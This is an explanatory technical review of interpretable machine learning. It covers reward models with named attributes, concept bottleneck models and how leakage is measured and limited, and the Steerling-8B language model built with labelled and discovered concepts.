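With 40 labelled clips, COLLIE kept the robot out of most of the forbidden ground that METRA explored. It lost little coverage where most of the ground was safe. The difference on the hole task was 30 squares, well within the variation between runs. Keeping the robot in range was harder, and a hand-written weight did this much better than the labels. A simulated teacher produced the labels by applying the task's rules, so human labellers might do worse.

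The paper's text claims that COLLIE has the highest average reward on all three tasks, but its table shows that DIAYN has the highest average for staying in range. DIAYN's robot hardly moves, so it never leaves the permitted area. COLLIE's best single skill scored 674 on that task, compared with 245 for DIAYN. Coverage matters more than safety only if someone will select a skill before using it.

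### Attributes in reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. Its single score mixes everything that influenced those choices. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the score into 19 attributes named in advance, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It learns to score each attribute from ratings, and a second network weights the attributes according to the user's request.

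A developer can then see which attributes raised an answer's score, but the labels overlap, since many of the ratings rose with the answer's length. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from the other scores until the correlation disappeared. As in the example of caution and courtesy, the adjusted variable is not quite what the raters scored, since "helpfulness" now means helpfulness beyond what an answer's length would predict.

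A list written in advance also can't include preferences that nobody expected. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli, Min and colleagues (2025) start from the choices people made between pairs of answers. They train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the paired answers, have a language model describe the resulting latent variables, and test which of them predict the choice. Across seven data sets, a small number of these variables accounted for most of what an ordinary reward model could predict. One of them showed that users of LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, tend to vote against answers that refuse a request, even when the alternative is toxic. A model trained on those votes can learn never to refuse, which few developers would choose to reward. The researchers reversed the labels on the harmful examples, and the models they trained on the corrected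 data were safer without performing worse in general.

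## Classifiers trained on concept labels

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) works much like ArmoRM, but it predicts a class instead of a score. A network $g$ turns an input $x$ into predicted concepts, $\hat c = g(x)$, and a second function $f$ turns those into a predicted label, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. For a photograph of a bird, $\hat c$ might contain 0.95 for "red breast" and 0.10 for "hooked beak", and $\hat y$ would be a species. The training data include both the true concepts $c$ and the true label $y$, so training uses two losses, $\mathcal{L}_c(\hat c, c)$ for the concepts and $\mathcal{L}_y(\hat y, y)$ for the label.

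Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train such a model. In independent training, engineers fit $g$ to the true concepts, fit $f$ to predict the label from the true concepts, and connect the two only afterwards. In sequential training, they fit $g$ first and then fit $f$ to the predictions of $g$. In joint training, they fit both at once by minimising

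$$\lambda\, \mathcal{L}_c(g(x), c) + \mathcal{L}_y(f(g(x)), y).$$

With $\lambda = 0$, joint training produces an ordinary network whose intermediate values are named after concepts but not trained to match them. The choice of training method affects what those values can come to mean. In independent training, $f$ learns only what the true concepts imply about the label, whereas in joint training $g$ can shift a concept's value to help $f$ predict the label, subject to a penalty weighted by $\lambda$.

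### Birds and knees

The idea goes back to at least 2009, but the usual reference is *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). Koh and colleagues trained models to grade the severity of osteoarthritis from 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as narrowing of the joint. They also trained models to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They reported that the models' label accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks, and that the models predicted the concepts with less error than linear probes on those networks.

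These results are now mostly of historical interest, but the bird data are still widely used, so it matters how they were labelled. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and found that 72 used the bird data. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), one annotator per photograph originally recorded 312 attributes, along with how certain they were. Koh and colleagues kept 112 attributes and took a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same concept labels.

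The vote removes many annotators' mistakes, but it also gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels. A photograph can be labelled "red breast" even if a branch hides the breast, and a network can predict that label by recognising the species from the head. High concept accuracy on these data is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the named body part. The knee data don't have this problem, because two knees with the same severity grade can have different concept labels, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) points out.

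### What concept labels cost

Some recent comparisons find almost no loss of accuracy. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trained an ordinary network and a CBM on each of five data sets. The ordinary network identified 77.4 percent of bird photographs and the CBM 77.6 percent. The figures were 91.6 and 91.1 percent on AwA2, a set of animal photographs, and 72.1 and 73.8 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

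But the researchers had deliberately left concepts off the lists. The bird model, for example, had labels for only 12 of 27 groups of attributes. The results on MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm, are even more surprising. The CBM had to predict an object's shape from concepts that reveal little about shape, yet it reached 99.9 percent accuracy. Two variants that restrict what passes from the concepts to the label predictor reached 24.2 percent. The CBM must therefore have been using information about shape that was not part of the concepts' meanings.

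Skirzyński and colleagues compared the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) with that of an ordinary network on small drawings they generated of two types of toy robot. A known rule determines each robot's type from features such as the mouth, feet and knees. The ordinary network classified 88 percent of new robots correctly, while a CBM with labels for seven of the rule's eight features classified 84.5 percent correctly. The CBM lost accuracy because its detectors mispredicted some concepts. In particular, they recognised knees no better than chance at such a low resolution.

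The concept labels helped on a second task, checking completed sudoku boards. The 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid if all 27 are true. The models could decline to decide a board, but their target was 99 percent accuracy on the boards they did decide. The CBM decided 80 percent of the boards and the ordinary network decided 3 percent. Skirzyński and colleagues think that learning the constraints separately from the rule makes the task easier. However, the CBM's network also grouped the digits by row, column and block, which the ordinary network did not, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

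### One bit in a constant concept

Suppose that a data set contains two equally common bird species, A and B, and that one of the concepts is "has wings". This is true of every bird, so the true concept reveals nothing about the species. Now suppose that a trained model outputs 0.9 for every photograph of A and 0.6 for every photograph of B. Both values are above 0.5 and count as correct, so the concept accuracy is 100 percent. But $f$ can identify the species by checking whether the value is above 0.75. Before it receives the value, its uncertainty about the species is

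$$H(y) = -\tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac12 = 1 \text{ bit},$$

and afterwards it is zero. The value of "has wings" therefore carries one full bit about the species, which is everything there is to know. A person who reads 0.6 will probably take it to mean that the wings are hard to see.

This is leakage, and joint training encourages it. With the usual logarithmic loss, outputs of 0.9 and 0.6 add an average of $\tfrac12(0.11 + 0.51) = 0.31$ to the concept loss, but they lower the label loss from $\ln 2 = 0.69$, the loss from guessing, to almost zero. The total loss therefore falls for any $\lambda$ below about 2.2. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't rule out leakage, because the model can encode the label in smaller differences. Outputs of 0.999 and 0.99 add only 0.0055 on average, and a sufficiently sensitive $f$ can still distinguish them.

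Experiments agree with this calculation. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage falls as $\lambda$ rises but levels off above zero, and that values of about 10 or more make training worse in other ways. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used $\lambda = 1$ for the knees and only 0.01 for the birds.

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. One of its concepts is the tumour's grade, meaning how aggressive the cells look. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept records that. If the model encodes the spread in the value for grade, a doctor who corrects the grade will also unknowingly change what the model computes about the spread.

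### Measuring leakage

Since concept accuracy cannot detect leakage, researchers have proposed several other measures. The simplest is surplus accuracy, which compares the model with the best predictor that uses only the true concepts:

$$\text{surplus} = \mathrm{acc}\big(f(\hat c)\big) - \mathrm{acc}\big(f^*(c)\big).$$

In the example of the two species, a predictor given only the fact that every bird has wings is right half the time, so the surplus is 50 points. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) makes this kind of comparison to show that a model probably leaks. A surplus of zero does not rule out leakage, because errors in other concepts can cancel the gain.

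Parisini and colleagues measure information instead of accuracy. Their concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the label, compared with the true concept:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Inter-concept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other. Let $N(a, b) = I(a; b) / \sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$ be the information that two variables share, scaled by their entropies. Then

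$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; N(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big).$$

The scores for a whole model are averages over its concepts or pairs of concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts together and ask what the predicted ones reveal about the label to someone who already knows the true ones:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

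A second example shows how these measures can disagree. Let $c_1$ be "red wings" and $c_2$ be "red breast". Each is true of half the birds, independently of the other, and the label is 1 if either is true. For $c_2$, the model outputs 0.9 if the breast is red and 0.1 if not. For $c_1$, it outputs 0.9 if the wings are red, 0.4 if only the breast is red, and 0.1 if neither is. Rounding always gives the right answer for both concepts, but the value for the wings also contains information about the breast.

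| Measure | "Has wings" | "Red wings" |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Surplus accuracy | 50 points | 0 |
| CTL of the concept | 1 | 0.62 |
| ICL with the other concept | – | 0.41 |
| Information beyond the true concepts | 1 bit | 0 |

In the second example, the true concepts already determine the label, so surplus accuracy and Makonnen and colleagues' measure are both zero. CTL and ICL are nonzero because the value named "red wings" represents something other than red wings. An engineer needs Makonnen and colleagues' measure to check whether the concept list as a whole accounts for the label, and CTL and ICL to check whether an individual concept value can be trusted.

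Parisini and colleagues checked their scores, CTL and ICL, against a more direct sign of leakage. They gave each model's label predictor the true concepts and recorded how far its accuracy fell below that of a predictor trained on true concepts. Two models trained on images of coloured shapes show why leakage needs a measure separate from accuracy. Both predicted every concept and label correctly, but when given the true concepts, one matched the reference predictor and the other fell 67 points below it. CTL and ICL identified the worse model.

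Across eight data sets, CTL's correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and ICL's from 0.41 to 0.86. Both correlations were lowest on photographs of skin lesions, where CTL explains about a quarter of the variation in the loss between models. An older score, based on how well one concept's value predicts another's, had a correlation of −0.06 on the same photographs.

Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data with known amounts of leakage. Their estimates generally fell when the leakage did, but some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. Negative estimates occurred with small data sets, and more often with some of the classifiers used for the estimate than with others, so a leakage score depends partly on the choice of classifier.

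### A leakage score of zero

CTL and ICL use the predicted concepts, which is enough only if the model predicts the label from them. In several variants of the CBM, the label depends less strictly on those predictions. A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors for each concept from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". It mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability and passes the mixture to the label predictor. A probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) represents each concept as a normal distribution over vectors. An energy-based CBM (ECBM) learns how well the concepts, label and image fit together, and predicts the label from the image until a person corrects a concept.

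Skirzyński and colleagues computed CTL and ICL for all four designs on the robot task. For the robots whose predicted type was most likely to change, they also replaced the finer values behind each model's yes-or-no answers with the answers themselves. A model that relies only on the concepts should perform just as well after this replacement.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with its own yes-or-no answers |
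|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The ECBM has the best leakage scores of the four models. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that it predicts the label from the image, so its concept values need not carry extra information. The score describes those values correctly, but it does not show that the concepts explain the label. The plain CBM scores worse because its concept values carry some extra information, although its label predictor learned from true concepts and does not use it. CTL measures the information in the concept values regardless of whether the model uses it. The leakage scores come from a single training run, but the gap between the ECBM and the other models is large.

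### An added penalty

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in a CBM does not restrict information. Let $z_j$ be the internal variable from which the model predicts concept $c_j$. The concept loss ensures that $z_j$ contains everything needed to predict $c_j$, but it does not penalize $z_j$ for containing other information, so $z_j$ could even encode the whole image.

Their alternative, the minimal CBM, adds a second small predictor that works in the other direction and guesses $z_j$ from the true concept. Training then penalises the difference between the guess and what the encoder computed from the image:

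$$\gamma \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_j \mid x) \,\Vert\, q(z_j \mid c_j)\big).$$

For a yes-or-no concept, $q$ is a bell curve centred on 3 if the concept is true and on −3 if it is false. The encoder's distribution has the same width, so the penalty for one concept is half the squared distance between the two centres. In the example of the two species, outputs of 0.9 and 0.6 correspond to internal values of about 2.2 and 0.4 in a standard CBM. "Has wings" is true of both species, so the target is 3 and the penalties are 0.3 and 3.4. Both penalties are zero only when both species have the value 3, and the variable can then no longer be used to tell the species apart.

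To see how well this works, Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the internal variables reveal about factors missing from the concept list. The table gives this next to label accuracy, as a percentage of the uncertainty about those factors, not counting what the listed concepts already reveal.

| Data | Missing information retained: CBM | Strictest penalty | Label accuracy: CBM | Strictest penalty |
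|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the two artificial data sets, the penalty worked as intended. Label accuracy fell sharply because the concepts contain little information about the label, and the earlier 99.9 percent came almost entirely from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because predictions now rely less on information outside the concepts. Concept accuracy hardly changed, falling by half a point or less on the three sets of photographs.

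The evidence is much weaker on photographs. For CIFAR-10, the strictest penalty removed about one twentieth of the measured leakage and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. For birds, the reduction in leakage is within the variation between runs. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to remove leakage completely on such varied data.

Their measure also depends on which missing factors they chose to check. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, the retained information fell to 2.5 percent while the accuracy stayed at 100 percent. The listed concepts alone support an accuracy of only about 30 percent, so the variables must still have contained the label in some form the measure didn't cover. The ECBM retained 47.1 percent on the same data, slightly more than an ordinary network. CTL would probably have missed this, because it examines the concept predictions and not the encoding of the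 image behind them.

### The reply from incomplete lists

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage, arguing that concept lists in practice are almost always incomplete. Labels are expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if nobody labelled scales. The input then contains information about the task label that the concepts lack, so $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is well above zero, and a model restricted to the concepts can't use that information.

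Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes to control leakage instead of removing it. Divide each concept's representation $\hat C_i$ into a part $\bar C_i$ that changes when somebody corrects the concept, and a remainder $R_i$. Leakage is benign under two conditions:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C), \qquad I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

The first, sufficiency, requires the remainders to contain all the information about the label that the concepts lack. The second, localisation, requires $\bar C_i$ to contribute what the true concept would. Here $C_{-i}$ stands for all the other concepts. To encourage both properties, training includes an extra label loss, computed after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that this loss promotes sufficiency under standard assumptions. The claim that it also promotes localisation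 is only a hypothesis, based on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions.

In the main experiment, the bird models had only 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM, which has very little leakage, identified 47.6 percent of the photographs. A hybrid model with 500 additional unlabelled variables and the extra loss identified 73.3 percent, and it predicted the concepts almost as well as the CBM did. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five variables with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.3 of the five with the independent CBM, while two independent CBMs trained with different seeds shared 4.5. Without the extra loss, the hybrid shared only 2.0 with the independent CBM.

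Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the hybrid uses the concepts much as the non-leaky model does. The five largest weights are weak evidence for this, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The unlabelled variables are the obvious source of the hybrid's advantage of nearly 26 points, so they must have changed the predicted species for many photographs. The list of concepts doesn't show which photographs were affected.

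The two-species example tests both arguments because its concept list, "has wings", is extremely incomplete. A joint CBM can reach 100 percent accuracy with a misleading value for wings. With the penalty, the value is accurate, but the model has to guess the species. A hybrid can output the same value for wings in both species and use an unnamed variable to tell them apart, so both the concept and the label are correct. Espinosa Zarlenga is therefore right that the model needs the missing information, but it should not encode that information in a variable named after a concept, as Almudévar and colleagues rightly argue.

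The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, a separate variable for task-relevant information that the concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such a variable as leakage, and lists Almudévar and colleagues' penalty among the methods that encourage benign leakage. They still disagree about whether a partial explanation is good enough. Espinosa Zarlenga sees no reason to prefer a less accurate model if its concepts explain no more than those of a more accurate one. One reason would be that a user of the less accurate model at least knows what its answer depends on.

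Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with trained models on the robot task. They replaced the true concept "pointy feet" with six specific foot shapes, the ones an annotator would have seen in the training data. Four new shapes appeared on 40 percent of the test robots, and for these robots all six foot concepts were false. The plain CBM classified 77.6 percent of all test robots correctly, the CEM 85.8 percent and the ProbCBM 86.1 percent. Letting in extra information improved accuracy, as the defence of leakage predicts, but neither the CEM nor the ProbCBM reached the ordinary network's 88 percent.

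The CEM helped less where the list of concepts was incomplete. On robots with new foot shapes, its accuracy ranged from 71 to 83 percent over four runs, while a plain CBM with every listed concept correct reached 77 percent. The CEM's vectors did contain the missing property: a probe trained on robots with new shapes could tell pointy feet from flat ones at least 99 percent of the time. But a probe trained on the familiar shapes got between 30 and 90 percent right on the new ones. The vectors held the information in a form that a label predictor trained on the familiar shapes could not use. An incomplete list can also damage what a model learns from the image. The ECBM reached only 74.0 percent overall, and it gained about 8 points when Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without the concept losses.

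### Labels from machines

A list of 50 concepts requires 50 labels for every image, so many engineers now get their labels from other models. A language model can propose the concepts, and CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can score how well each image matches each concept. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the resulting classifiers still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and that the approach only works for concepts that people can put into words and that the model providing the labels can recognize.

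Skirzyński and colleagues compared expert and machine sources on the robots. The table shows label accuracy in percent.

| Source of the concepts | CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Features from the true rule | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| Annotators' list, correct labels | 77.6 | 85.8 |
| Annotators' list, labels from CLIP | 71.9 | 84.8 |
| List written by a language model | 72.7 | 85.3 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 | 83.8 |

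The CEM is about equally accurate with every source, so its label accuracy can't be used to judge the quality of its concepts. The CBM loses several points of accuracy with machine-supplied concepts, and this loss understates the problem. When Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the CBM's concept scores with its own yes-or-no answers, its accuracy on the affected robots fell by 5 to 11 points for the three machine-supplied sets and did not change for the other two. The model had learned to classify robots from small differences in the scores rather than from whether the concepts were present.

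They found a similar pattern on real images. Here they compared the accuracy of each model with its predicted concepts and with the true ones:

| Data | Source of the concepts | Predicted concepts | True concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Clinicians | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Skin lesions | CLIP | 69.7 | 68.8 |
| Birds, 25 species | Annotators | 39.6 | 70.6 |
| Birds, 25 species | CLIP | 84.8 | 44.5 |

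The CLIP-based bird model predicts twice as well as the one trained on annotators' labels, partly because the annotators' model used the original labels for each photograph, without the majority vote. But supplying true concepts improves the annotators' model by 31 points and makes the CLIP-based model 40 points worse. This drop shows that the CLIP-based model's predicted label depended on something in the scores other than the named concepts. It doesn't prove that CLIP mislabelled the birds, because supplying a true concept meant replacing its CLIP score with a typical high or low one, and on the robots such a replacement did harm even when it agreed with the model's own answer. The bird figures come from a single run.

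Direct checks of machine-supplied labels are rarer, because they require the expert labels that engineers were trying to avoid. On CIFAR-10, where GPT-3 supplied the concept list, the models of Almudévar and colleagues predicted about 85 percent of the concept labels correctly, compared with 96 percent for birds. Those figures measure agreement with the labels, not whether the labels are right. With the robots, the true concepts are known. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model that accepts images, answered about 80 percent of the questions about their features correctly, the same as a simulated human expert. The expert's errors were spread evenly over the features, but the language model was right about knees only half the time, no better than chance, and knees were the concept that the classifier most needed help with.

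## Language models trained with labelled and unlabelled concepts together

The hybrid bird classifier combined 22 labelled concepts with 500 unlabelled variables that could hold any other information. Models that generate images or text need unlabelled variables even more, because they have to reproduce everything in a picture or a paragraph, and no list of concepts covers all of it. A classifier only has to keep the information that distinguishes its classes.

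*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* traces the design that combines labelled and unlabelled concepts to concept bottleneck generative models, which Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and others introduced in 2024. Such a model encodes an input as labelled concepts $c$ and an unlabelled remainder $u$, and generates its output from both. An extra loss pushes the vectors for $u$ towards right angles with the vectors for $c$, so that $u$ doesn't just repeat $c$.

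Ismail is also a co-founder of Guide Labs, a company that builds language models this way. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (2025), Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo compared models with and without a concept module at three sizes. Some of the models predicted the next token, and others were diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. Each pair's average scores on five standard tests stayed close throughout training, especially for the larger models. The module detected labelled concepts about equally well at every size.

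Guide Labs announced a full version of Steerling-8B in February 2026, and the longer paper followed in August. It is a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

### From raw text to 33,732 labels

Earlier concept lists for language models were narrow. Sun and colleagues (2025), for example, had ChatGPT define concepts for tasks such as sorting news articles. Steerling's developers needed labels for over a trillion tokens of web pages, research papers, mathematics and code, so they automated the labelling.

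The first step was to cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them a few sentences long. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, then described each chunk with 10 to 15 short tags. For a passage about the Pokémon cartoon, the tags included "anime", "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "fishing-techniques". Across all chunks, the model produced 14 million different tags.

A program then turned the tags into vectors and grouped similar ones, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. Mistral scored the clusters for coherence, and the developers discarded about 17,000. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each of the rest. The developers then merged near-duplicates and added 126 labels from fixed lists, mostly for tone and for references to demographic groups, which brought the total to 33,732 concepts.

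Finally, they trained a smaller network on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks to predict these labels, then used it to annotate all 11 billion chunks of the training data. The meanings are therefore imposed on Steerling, but they began as structure that a clustering program found in text, and no expert chose them.

The labels are noisy. Mistral also scored their relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 "moderately present". Concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50, while the trained annotator's labels for new chunks averaged 2.94. The developers count a score of 2 as a success. In small samples of the tags and the concepts derived from them, human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, so Mistral's scores do not seem too high. But the raters did not score the annotator's labels, which Steerling learned from. The developers also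 tested some of the concept names with human raters, but this did not test whether the labels are on the right chunks.

### Known, discovered and residual parts

For each token, the main network computes a hidden state $h$, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model then scores every possible token $y$ with the product $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$, called a logit, where $W_y$ is the token's learned vector. Steerling has a concept module that first splits the hidden state into three parts:

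$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u.$$

The number $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is the model's estimate of whether known concept $i$ is present, and $K_i$ is the vector it learns for that concept. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ play the same roles for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. In the final version, the model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones for each token.

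The output layer only multiplies and adds, so every logit splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = A + B + R, \qquad A = \sum_i k_i\, W_y^\top K_i, \qquad B = \sum_j u_j\, W_y^\top U_j, \qquad R = W_y^\top \varepsilon.$$

The known part $A$ and the discovered part $B$ are each a sum of one number per concept, and $R$ is the residual's contribution. If the model writes "verdict", a user can look up how much a concept such as "criminal trials" added to that word's logit.

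This split is exact even if the concepts are badly trained. Suppose that one entry of $h$ is 10. If the known and discovered parts supply 6 and 3, the residual is 1. If they supply 2 and −1, the residual is 9, and the output layer still receives 10. The developers acknowledge that $\bar h$ always equals $h$ when the model keeps its residual, so deleting the concept module from the finished model would not change its text as long as nobody edits the concepts. The split is informative only if the residual is small and the known concepts match their labels, and both depend on training.

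The developers are only partly right to argue that the module also avoids superposition, in which a network packs more directions into a space than the space has dimensions. Researchers don't have to search for the directions, but 33,732 known vectors in 4,096 dimensions still have to overlap. The discovered vectors overlap even more, because the developers confined all 101,196 of them to 256 dimensions to save parameters.

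### Four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses with equal weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}.$$

The language-modelling loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ penalises wrong guesses for masked tokens, so that the model learns to write.

The concept loss ties the known concepts to their labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't state which words express the concept, so the model combines its estimates for the masked tokens $t$ in the chunk:

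$$k_i^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{i,t}).$$

If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the combined probability is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. A high estimate for one token is enough to satisfy a positive label. The loss treats a concept without a label as absent, although the annotator may have missed it.

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between $\hat u$ and $h - \hat k^{\text{true}}$, where $\hat k^{\text{true}}$ is the sum of the vectors for the concepts that the annotator marked. The discovered concepts therefore learn to represent what the labels leave out, which keeps the residual small.

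The independence loss discourages the discovered part from repeating the known part by penalising the covariance between every entry of $\hat k$ and every entry of $\hat u$. This limits what the discovered concepts can mean. If legal texts tend to have long sentences and no label covers sentence length, a discovered variable that isn't allowed to covary with "law" can represent only the part of sentence length that the topic doesn't predict, much as the exclusive "caution" variable left out the caution that goes along with courtesy.

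The reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the network that computes the discovered part. In this respect, the network resembles a sparse autoencoder trained alongside the language model instead of afterwards.

Early in training, the model's estimates of the known concepts are close to random, and an output layer that relied on them would learn from noise. The developers therefore replace $\hat k$ with $\hat k^{\text{true}}$ at first. This also limits leakage, because training on the language-modelling loss can't encode extra information in a value that comes from the annotator. But no annotator supplies labels when the finished model generates text, so the model must also be trained on its own estimates. The developers lower the probability of substitution from 1 to 0.5 during the first half of the main training run, and then to 0 in a shorter final phase. They do something similar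 for the discovered part, with $h - \hat k^{\text{true}}$ as the substitute.

A test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters supports the gradual schedule. When the probability fell to 0 early, the match between concepts and the words they promote stalled at about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the probability had a minimum of 0.5, the match reached about 3.7. The model's language ability was the same in both cases.

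### What the module costs

The module's share of all parameters falls as the main network grows, from about 89 percent when the main network has 10 million parameters to about 4 percent in Steerling-8B. The developers expect it to fall below 1 percent in the largest models, but this assumes a fixed number of concepts, and they hope to reach millions. The known part needs two parameters for every pair of concept and hidden-state entry. At Steerling's width of 4,096, a million labelled concepts would need $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now.

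To measure the module's effect on performance, the developers trained next-token and diffusion models of various sizes with and without it, and fitted curves of loss against training compute. The last column shows the fitted limit of the loss with unlimited parameters and data, with its 90 percent interval.

| Model | Fall in loss with ten times the compute | Limit of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
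| Next-token with concepts | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Taken literally, these fits predict that models with concepts will eventually overtake models without them. The developers argue, more plausibly, that the fixed list of concepts overloads the smallest models, which makes the later improvement look steeper. They conclude that the module imposes "a small, fixed offset" on scaling. The fits suggest that the penalty shrinks as models grow, but the intervals are too wide to show how much of it remains in a large model.

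The experiment also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude the paper describes. Its target budgets run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, roughly 250 times the largest budget. One of the fits predicted its loss fairly well (2.61, compared with an actual 2.72), while a simpler one predicted 2.25. The loss of a model with concepts is therefore reasonably predictable, but the paper doesn't show how much the concepts affect the loss at that size, because it includes no 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way without them.

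The developers compared Steerling with other organisations' open models, which they say used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The first two columns of results cover the base models, and the last covers versions trained to follow instructions, on a different set of six tests.

| Model | Average of seven tests | Average without the two maths tests | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 | 33.6 |
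| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 | 51.7 |

Steerling's base model scores about 11 percent below the average of the other six, which is respectable for its compute. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from mathematics, which the developers emphasised in the final phase of training. After instruction training, the gap to the others' average grows to about 26 percent. The models differ in data and methods as well as compute, so the table can't show how much of any gap is due to the concept module.

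### Whether interpretability improves with scale

The developers claim that models become easier to understand as they get larger. They base this on four measures they chose, three of which follow directly from the training losses. The table shows Steerling-8B after the main training run, after the final phase and after instruction training.

| Measure | Better when | Related loss | Main run | Final phase | Instructions |
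|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | concept | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | independence | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | higher | reconstruction | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (1–5) | higher | none in the main run | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

In the smaller models, all four measures improved with compute. This shows that bigger models do better at what their training rewards, which is useful to know because a large network might have learned to bypass the constraints. The improvement is weaker evidence that people can understand bigger models better. Using different measures, Ismail and colleagues had found that only independence improved with size, while concept detection stayed flat.

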